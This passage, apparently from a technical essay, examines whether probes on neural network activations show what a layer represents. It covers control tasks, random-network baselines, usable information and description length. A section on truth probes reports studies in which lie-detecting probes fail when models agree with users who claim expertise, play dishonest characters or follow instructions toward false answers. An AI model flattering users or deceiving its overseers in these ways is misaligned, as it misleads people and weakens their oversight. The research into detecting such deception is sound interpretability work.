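The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning here that no d of them lie on a common flat surface through the origin. It also assumes a classifier without a constant term, but adding one is equivalent to adding a dimension. For four points in a plane and a classifier with a constant term, d is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3), or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels,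 as in the example of A and B.

If N activations in d dimensions are in general position, a linear probe can fit all 2ᴺ two-class labellings of them when N is no larger than d, and exactly half when N is twice d. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer. Under the same assumption, a linear probe on one layer can fit any labelling of 4,096 inputs and half the labellings of 8,192. With 10,000 inputs, the share falls below one in 10⁷⁰.

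With a layer of that size in the horse classifier, a linear probe could fit any labels for the 1,000 images, even labels chosen by coin toss. In practice this may require very large weights, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192.

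Cover's count applies only to the images the probe is trained on. A probe that has fitted a separate coin toss for each of 1,000 images will do no better than chance on new images, because their coin tosses are unrelated to the earlier ones. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer represents anything, but a good score on held-out images might be.

Even a held-out score can mislead if one answer is much more common than the other. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) proposed that a group of units denotes a property if a second model can predict the property from their activations with performance above some threshold. Allen tested this on a network trained to choose which chess piece to move. A linear probe for whether White was in check scored 95 per cent on held-out boards. But White was in check on only 4.7 per cent of boards, so answering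 "no" every time would score about the same.

Allen therefore also reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score for check was only 0.09. Allen concluded that a linear probe could predict which side had the more valuable pieces, because it was 77 per cent accurate with an F1 of 0.86. But a probe that always gave the more common answer would be 76 per cent accurate with the same F1, so the linear result is hardly evidence of denotation.

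### Control tasks

A probe trained on random labels can generalise if the test items also appeared in training. This often happens with words, because most words in a new sentence also appear in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options.

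In the control task, each distinct word has a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. "Ran", for example, might be labelled an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe's success on the real task is not due to memorising words.

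| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 on the control. Dropout, a common technique for limiting such probes that randomly switches off some of their inputs and units during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe was much more selective, but linear probes can also memorise, and this one learned random labels well enough to be right about 71 per cent of words.

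Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity being easier to access there. If so, its higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

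Others doubt that control accuracy measures the right thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which favours bigger probes for other reasons, points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. The best model for the control task only memorises each word's label, so the task is very unlike real grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74 per cent on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. An injective layer carries full information about which word it received, and therefore about any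 label that depends only on the word.

Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

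They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' success, although some other correlate might.

### Probes on untrained networks

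Another baseline is a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study in which Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared trained networks with random ones and found that giving the probe less training data helped distinguish the two. With plenty of data, a probe may be able to memorise from either kind of network.

Information can also be linearly decodable from an untrained layer because it was already linearly decodable from the layer's input. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a random square matrix. The matrix has an inverse with probability 1, and a linear probe's weights can incorporate that inverse, so everything that was linearly decodable from the input is still linearly decodable from the output. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but much of what was linearly decodable may remain so. For example, the overall brightness of an image is linearly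 decodable from its pixels and could remain so through several untrained layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. They compared trained language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights to versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. Another language model wrote an explanation of what activated each direction, then used it to predict where in a text the direction would be active. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores were near chance for a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

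The directions in the random networks each tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and using better measures of how abstract a direction is. They also mention earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

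If linear decodability were enough for representation, a random network would represent any property that a linear probe can decode from it. A defender of this view could accept that, since a single unit added to the random network could also respond to the property. But a researcher who wants to know what a network has learned to represent needs the difference between a probe's scores on the trained network and on a random one.

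### What truth probes detect

A probe can generalise to new inputs, outperform its controls and still detect only a correlate of its target, such as the grass in pictures of horses. Truth probes, which researchers train on a language model's activations for true and false statements, face the same difficulty. Researchers often hope to use them to detect when a model outputs a statement despite having the information to identify it as false.

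Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two early probing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. In one case, probes trained on ordinary statements failed on their negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe.

Poulis and colleagues found that probe results also depend on the layer. They trained linear probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they scored nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. We would expect this if the probes detected whether the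 city and country match, as they do in true affirmative statements and false negated ones.

The probes transferred well to negated statements from the middle layers onwards. Consistent with this, at layer 7 a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, while a general direction, which tracks truth regardless of negation, explained about 10 per cent. By layer 12 the two explained equal shares, and in later layers the general direction dominated. A researcher who tested only layer 7 and only statements without "not" would have had near-perfect held-out results for the wrong property. Even in later layers, the probes transferred much less well to tasks that needed several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany.

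*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how well a classifier given only the wording of statements would transfer between the sets used to test published probes. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier scored 0.49, about chance, so wording doesn't explain that transfer. When probes trained on "larger than" were tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier scored 0. A smaller model's probe did little better, at 0.07, while a bigger model's probe scored 0.55.

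Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely, across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these did well on the others. The probes mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specific ones.

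That result is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it may seem. Suppose true statements about geography move the activations along one direction and true statements about arithmetic along another, and neither subject affects the other's direction. The sum of the two directions separates truth from falsehood in both subjects, even though the network encodes nothing common to both. This may happen in real networks, because *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks often point in nearly unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues did find several general directions at right angles to one another, which this example would not produce. But they define a truth direction by what it can decode, and altering activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse.

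von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the correlates that truth probes might be detecting. They built three sets of examples in which truth went against another property:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- A character's belief: the prompt asks the model to play someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
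- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the rule, as "(13)", and the false one follows it, as "[11]".

All eight existing probes that the researchers tested were linear, and each failed at least one of the three tests. Many also failed on false statements that models produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probes differed mainly in their training data, so the failures came largely from what the training examples had in common besides truth. A new linear probe, trained partly on correct answers that broke an instruction and incorrect ones that followed it, passed all three tests. This is better evidence that the probe detects truth, but only as opposed to the three correlates that the researchers thought to test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related confusion between truth and the answer that the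 instructions prescribe, and warns that a score below chance does not show that the model has lost the information about what is true.

### What a linear probe can miss

The claim that representation requires linear decodability also has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues describe work on whether a linear map can turn a language model's state for a subject, such as a country, into its state for a related object, such as the country's capital. This worked well for capitals but not for companies' chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. If a model reliably names a company's chief executive, it would be odd to say that it represents nothing about who runs the company just because one linear method fails.

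Networks can use such information because they aren't linear. In the example of A and B, two further units are enough. One outputs A + B, and the other outputs A + B − 1, or zero if that is negative. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives 1 when exactly one of A and B is on. Each transformer layer normally contains a small network with its own hidden layer, so a single layer can extract a property that no linear probe could decode from its input. Whether that counts as one further stage of processing depends on whether we count units or whole layers.

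A linear probe can also fail when there are more features than dimensions, because the directions that represent the features overlap and a probe for one partly picks up others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation vector is a sum of directions for the features present, from linear accessibility, in which a linear decoder can recover each feature. The paper proves that linear and nonlinear decoders differ in what they can recover when features outnumber dimensions.

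Baker and colleagues see similar problems for the brain. A linear decoder may be too limited, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. It may also be too powerful, because connections between neurons are typically sparse and a later neuron may be unable to compute every weighted sum that a decoder can.

### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists have debated this inference for years, because they train classifiers on brain activity in much the same way. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued in 2019 against what they called the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They accepted that a link between the activity and behaviour is valuable evidence, but they didn't think it was enough to fix the problem.

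Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends decoding but restricts it to what later brain areas can decode, which may be less than an experimenter can. If a scanner and a nonlinear classifier recover information that no later area could extract, changing that information would not affect what the animal does or how it does it. Heemskerk cites a study in which only part of the information that experimenters could decode was related to eventual behaviour.

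Heemskerk's main example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and colour. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of these numbers, and from about 200 cells they could reconstruct the face the animal was looking at. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds performed the same mathematical operation, so Heemskerk argues that only their contents distinguish them.

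Heemskerk concedes that even here Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they could decode themselves. The hypothesis that the macaque's brain decodes faces in the same way needs further tests. For an artificial network, a researcher can begin by inspecting the later weights. If they all map a direction to zero, nothing later in the network can decode a property from it, even though a linear probe may do so perfectly.

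## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

Linear probes are only one kind of limited reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lets the researcher specify any set of predictors and then measure, in bits, how much the best of them can learn about one variable from another. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An analyst without that power can learn almost nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes them far more useful to the analyst without changing their Shannon information.

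### Information relative to a set of predictors

A predictive family, V, is the set of predictors the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to each possible value y of the target. It also makes a prediction when it has no input (∅). Xu and colleagues add a technical requirement called optional ignorance: the reader can always disregard the input. A linear probe does this when its weights are all zero, because its prediction then depends only on its constant term.

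The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without an input. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with X as the input:

H_V(Y) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log₂ f[X](Y)],

where E is the average over all cases and the minimum is over the predictors in V. (Strictly, it is the infimum, a value that the predictors can approach even if none reaches it.) The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

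I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. It is also closely related to R², the share of a variable's variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose each predictor in V forecasts a bell curve with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of X. Xu and colleagues show that the V-information, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is then R² times the variance of Y. With an R² of 0.75 and a variance of 4, it is 3 nats, or about 4.3 bits.

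If X and Y are jointly normal, the mutual information in that example is only 1 bit. The V-information is higher because the fixed bell curve is much too narrow for Y, which makes the forecast without X worse than it needs to be. With an ordinary classification probe, V-information can't exceed mutual information, because the probe's constant term can match how common each label is.

### The exclusive-or in bits

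Units A and B from the discussion of linear probes show how the measure works. The property to predict is whether exactly one of them is on (their exclusive-or). If each unit is on half the time, independently of the other, the property has an entropy of 1 bit. A and B together determine it, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

Now let V be the set of logistic probes, linear probes that convert their weighted sum into a probability. The best one always assigns a probability of 0.5. A positive weight on A would improve the prediction when B is off but worsen it by more when B is on. The loss is 1 bit with or without the input, so the V-information is 0.

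A linear probe can still be right 75 per cent of the time by answering "yes" whenever at least one unit is on. But a logistic probe that does this must give "yes" its highest probability when both units are on, which is the case it gets wrong, and its average loss is above 1 bit.

As before, adding the hidden unit C, whose activation is the product of A and B, makes the property linearly decodable. With large enough weights, a logistic probe that reads all three units can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the V-information is 1 bit.

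| What the probe reads | Shannon information (bits) | Usable by a logistic probe (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| C alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

The argument that every layer represents everything relied on the data-processing inequality. V-information doesn't obey that inequality, so it avoids this triviality result and can rise from one layer to the next or during training.

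Xu and colleagues showed a similar difference with videos of digits that moved according to fixed rules. Mutual information was the same for every pair of frames, so it could not be used to tell which frames were close together in time. V-information, with image-generating networks of a particular design as the predictors, recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

### Three differences from Shannon information

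The first difference is that computation can create usable information, as adding C did. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to calling this a violation of the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

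Usable information can also be asymmetric. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from their product. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry using a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that change in steps according to a fixed rule. Transformers learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 as well as is theoretically possible, but they consistently fell short of the theoretical limit when predicting the starting row from the result.

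Representation is also asymmetric, but the asymmetry of usable information doesn't explain why. The faulty lamp and the coin each have two states, so a logistic probe can extract the full 0.31 bits in either direction. Even when extraction is easier in one direction, we can't infer from that alone which variable represents the other.

Researchers can estimate V-information with a guaranteed bound on the error if the predictor family is simple enough. For linear predictors with limited weights and vectors of limited length, Xu and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. This is an advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. But the bound is loose. With 10,000 examples and no vector longer than 1, it guarantees with 90 per cent probability that the error is below about 0.45 bits. A million examples reduce this to 0.045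 bits.

Limiting a probe's weights can make usable information depend on the scale of the activations, a difficulty that also arose with bins and noise. If a unit's activations are all divided by 10, an unrestricted probe can multiply its weight on that unit by 10 and predict just as well. A probe whose weights are already at the limit cannot make this adjustment, so the unit's usable information may fall even though only the scale has changed.

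### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as a language model's first layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. They train one probe on each and subtract the scores. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that this lowers a layer's score when it lacks information the baseline already has. Suppose a layer encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". It would score below the baseline because most words are unambiguous, even though it contained exactly the information the baseline lacked.

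In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline and the layer together, and the other receives the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(layer → property | baseline) = H_V(property | baseline) − H_V(property | baseline, layer).

With A and B as the baseline, the usual method attributes only 0.31 bits about the exclusive-or to C, the amount C provides alone, while conditional probing attributes the full 1 bit to it. The equivalent Shannon quantity is 0 because A and B determine C.

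Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo using linear probes. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first contextual layer did better than the second on parts of speech partly because it kept more information about the word itself. By the usual method, the first layer added 0.20 bits to the baseline and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers.

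In RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, the gain measured by the usual method fell from about 0.22 bits in the fourth layer to 0.18 in the twelfth, while the conditional gain fell only from 0.23 to 0.22. Most of the information the later layers had lost was available from the first layer. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

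### Scoring one input at a time

V-information is an average, but Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also define a score for a single input x with the correct label y:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the input and g is the best one without it. The score, called pointwise V-information, is positive if the input makes the correct label more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. For the horse unit's two states, a logistic probe can match the true probabilities exactly, which gives these scores for whether the image shows a horse:

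| Case | Images | Pointwise V-information (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Horse, unit on | 90 | +2.91 |
| Horse, unit off | 10 | −3.14 |
| Cow at night, unit on | 30 | −1.85 |
| No horse, unit off | 870 | +0.14 |

The average over all 1,000 images is 0.29 bits, the same as the mutual information.

A negative score means the unit misleads a reader about the image, but we can't use it to define misrepresentation without already knowing the unit's content. The 30 cows at night score negative if the property is *horse*, but +2.74 bits if it is *horse or cow at night*. V-information, like mutual information, is also higher for the wider property than for *horse*. Limiting the reader therefore solves the triviality problem but not the disjunction problem.

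Ethayarajh and colleagues used the score instead to find difficult or mislabelled examples. In three language datasets, the examples that BERT classified correctly scored on average 2.45 to 3.03 bits higher than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled, so a negative score can result from a wrong label as well as a misleading input. The score also depends on the rest of the data, so the review "That was great!" could score differently in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews.

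### Whose abilities should count?

The main objection to using V-information as a test of representation is that the amount depends on which family of probes the researcher picks. A and B provide no usable information about their exclusive-or to a logistic probe, but 1 bit to a probe with a small hidden layer. If representing a property means carrying usable information about it, then whether A and B represent their exclusive-or seems to depend on the researcher's choice of family.

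The choice of reader can matter in practice. Some developers try to make a network's features fair by training them so that a second network, the adversary, cannot predict an attribute such as race or gender from them. Xu and colleagues tested such features on three standard datasets. The features generally hid the attribute from the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds could extract more information about it. A developer who tested the features with only the first kind would wrongly conclude that the information was unusable.

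A defender can reply that dependence on a reader doesn't make the measure subjective. Once we fix the family and the distribution of inputs, V-information has a definite value. It depends on what the receiver can compute, much as Dretske's earlier definition depended on what the receiver knew.

Some questions about information also specify the reader, so the answers can differ between readers without conflicting. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used more than six million Etsy product listings to estimate how much a listing's text revealed about whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the information a language model could use rose by 0.143 bits, but a study with people found little or no change in the information humans could use.

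Hewitt and colleagues decline to say which family of probes is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a property. That is sensible for reporting an experiment, because others can check whether, for example, linear probes extract 0.9 bits about tense from a layer. But the claim that the layer represents tense doesn't specify a reader, so anyone who makes it still has to explain why linear probes are the right readers.

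### The network as its own reader

The most natural reader is the rest of the network. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the layer. They gave their probe the form of an attention head, the only component of a transformer that has access to several words at once, but trained its weights from scratch. The probe's task was to predict a sentence's syntax tree, a record of which words depend on which.

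They estimated that English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 25.5 from RoBERTa and 27.7 from ALBERT, a related model. It could not extract as much from an untrained model, so training had made the information more accessible. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier studies, extracted only 23 bits, which shows that using a poorly chosen family of probes can lead to underestimating what a head could extract.

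With its trained weights, no single BERT head produced a pattern that closely resembled a syntax tree, although several heads together might use the syntactic information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the heads could extract syntax, but leave open whether they do.

A single head is also only a small part of what comes after a layer. Including all the later layers, with any weights allowed, makes the measure less informative, even though it seems more faithful to the network. If some setting of layers 6 to 12 predicts tense well from layer 5, a reader of layer 4 can do at least as well by computing layer 5 with its actual weights and then using the same setting. Usable information can then never rise from one layer to the next, which in effect restores the data-processing inequality. A and B would already have the full 1 bit about their exclusive-or, because the next layer could compute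 C.

Suppose instead that we keep the later layers' trained weights and train only a new linear probe on the final layer. Every layer of a simple feed-forward network then gets the same score, because each layer's activations lead to the same final activations. The score measures only the final layer, so we can't use it to find where the information became usable.

Keeping trained weights can also break conditional probing. Hewitt and colleagues note that if a fixed first step mixes two inputs, the predictor may be unable to ignore one of them. This violates optional ignorance, the condition that guarantees usable information is never negative, so adding a layer could make the predictions worse.

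So "what the later layers can compute" describes several families, and they give different results. Harding, who uses probes as stand-ins for later layers, also has to choose among them. A researcher who picks a particular component can specify its family precisely and learn what that component could extract. But the researcher needs evidence about what the network does with the property to show that this component is the relevant one.

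### Readers with a limited computing budget

A family can also contain predictors that nobody could find. A large enough set of networks includes one whose weights contain the secret key to the encrypted messages. V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, so the messages would count as usable even if no feasible amount of training could produce that network. Finzi and colleagues criticise the measure for limiting the time it takes to run a predictor but not the time it takes to find one. In their own estimates, a single limit on computation covers both training and running a network.

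Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy separate the structure in data from what looks random to a reader with limited computing time. Both are defined using the program that, among those that run within the time limit, minimises the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and that average number of bits is its time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability.

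Finzi and colleagues tested this by training language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. The starting row determines the final row, so under every rule it carries complete Shannon information about the final row. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the final row almost perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. With rule 54, they improved slowly, and epiplexity was high because they had a lot of structure to learn.

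A larger compute budget doesn't always reveal more structure. In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose at first as the budget grew, probably because the models learned to track more of the patterns that move across the row. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, likely because this model had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly.

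Epiplexity measures how much a reader must learn to predict the data, not what an activation represents. But the length of the best program for predicting the data matters for probes too. If a reader needs a long program to predict tense from a layer's activations, much of the computation that identifies tense may happen in the program rather than in the network.

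## Description length and the search for a threshold

Probes on two layers can be equally accurate even though one had much more to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how much a probe has to learn as well as the errors it makes. They imagine that Alice has a layer's activations for a set of inputs and the correct label for each input. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

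If they already shared a trained probe p, Alice could send all n labels in

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, where xᵢ is the activation for input i and yᵢ is its label. This is the probe's total loss, so a better probe means a shorter message. With no probe at all, a uniform code that treats K labels as equally likely takes n log₂ K bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the bits it takes to give him one have to count too.

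### Two ways to pay for the probe

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights. Full precision would be wasteful, so she and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, which stays broad for any weight whose exact value hardly matters. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where θ stands for the weights, E averages over β, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β departs from α. The KL term is the price of the probe and the rest is the price of its errors.

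In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the result to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on in this way to the end:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations).

The sum runs over the blocks after the first, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. The code is short if a probe can learn the property from a few examples, because the early probes then predict well.

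Suppose there are 800 images, half of which show horses, and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. For simplicity, suppose also that each probe assigns the correct label the same probability throughout a block. With layer A, that probability is 0.9 after 100 training images, 0.95 after 200 and 0.99 after 400. With layer B, it is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99 at the same points.

| Labels sent | Total bits, layer A | Total bits, layer B |
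|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 115 | 200 |
| 400 | 130 | 303 |
| 800 | 136 | 309 |

After 400 images the two probes are equally accurate, so accuracy no longer distinguishes the layers. Their codelengths still differ, at 136 and 309 bits, compared with 800 bits for the uniform code.

On average, the saving in code length relative to the labels' entropy cannot exceed the mutual information between labels and activations. High mutual information is therefore necessary for a large saving but does not guarantee one.

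### Real labels and random ones

Voita and Titov revisited Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo between real part-of-speech labels and control labels, which assign each word a random part of speech. They trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on about 950,000 words. ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Online code, real (kilobits) | Online code, control (kilobits) |
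|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones, but the code for the control labels was about 75 per cent longer. The variational method shows why, because it also removes units that the probe doesn't need. It kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the control labels. Across ten probe designs, comparing accuracy on this layer led to what Voita and Titov consider the wrong conclusion eight times, while comparing codelength never did.

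A word's vector in layer 0 fully determines its control label, but not the part of speech of an ambiguous word such as "love". Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to how much information the layer carries, and calling it wrong assumes that real labels should score better than control labels. Accuracy did not show that the probe had to learn the control labels word by word because they follow no rule.

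Codelength also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, probes for parts of speech were 97.8 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent accurate when random matrices replaced the weights above layer 0. The online codes were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the random one.

These figures still depend on choices about the code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a family of models defines a code only once someone specifies how to combine its members' predictions. For the online code, the length also depends on the starting weights, the training method and the order of the examples.

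Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start with the description length and subtract the bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. They developed the measure to study how much a language model learns from fine-tuning, but it also works for a probe. The excess is about 124 bits for layer A and 297 for layer B, which is roughly how much each probe learned from the labels. For labels chosen by coin toss, the excess is close to zero because nothing the probe could learn would help it predict new cases. So a small excess favours a layer only if the final probe also predicts well. Donoway and colleagues say their measure concerns predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information".

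### How many examples the reader has seen

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build the amount of data into the definition of information. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N examples. The Bayesian mutual information from activations R to a property Z is

I_θ(R → Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | R, d_N),

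where each H_θ is the reader's average loss on real cases, without the activations and then with them. They choose priors that make this zero before the reader has seen any data. With unlimited data it approaches Shannon's mutual information, provided that the true probabilities are among those the reader considers possible. Otherwise it approaches the V-information for the reader's family of predictors.

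Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a reader with mistaken beliefs can do worse by using the evidence. In a simplified version of their example, X and Y are independent fair coins, but the reader initially believes they match with probability 2/3. The reader needs 1 bit to encode X without seeing Y and an average of 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

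Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in real probes too. With BERT and similar models, the values were negative when the probe had only a few English examples of grammatical relations between words, because it overfitted the models' high-dimensional vectors. The simpler fastText vectors helped from the start. When the probe predicted parts of speech instead, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText as the data grew. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they carry the same Shannon information, but the probe needed much more data to extract it from the random ones.

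Total codelength grows without limit as labels are added, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell's measure converges to a finite value, which they consider an advantage. But for a flexible enough probe, that value is the mutual information between the layer and the labels, which is the same for every injective layer. Layers then differ on this measure only when data is limited, so anyone who claims that particular layers represent a property must also specify how much data the probe gets.

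### A bend in the rate-distortion curve

In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, the philosopher Martínez looks for a threshold in how well a limited signal can summarise the world. An encoder turns a message into a signal, and a decoder tries to rebuild the message from it. The rate is the number of bits the signal may use. The distortion measures how far the rebuilt message is from the original, for example by the share of yes-or-no entries that are wrong. The rate-distortion curve shows the lowest rate that can achieve each level of distortion.

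For a fair coin, a rate of 0 means guessing, so the distortion, or error rate, is 0.5. As the rate rises to 1 bit per toss, the distortion falls smoothly to 0, passing through about 0.11 at half a bit, and no particular rate stands out.

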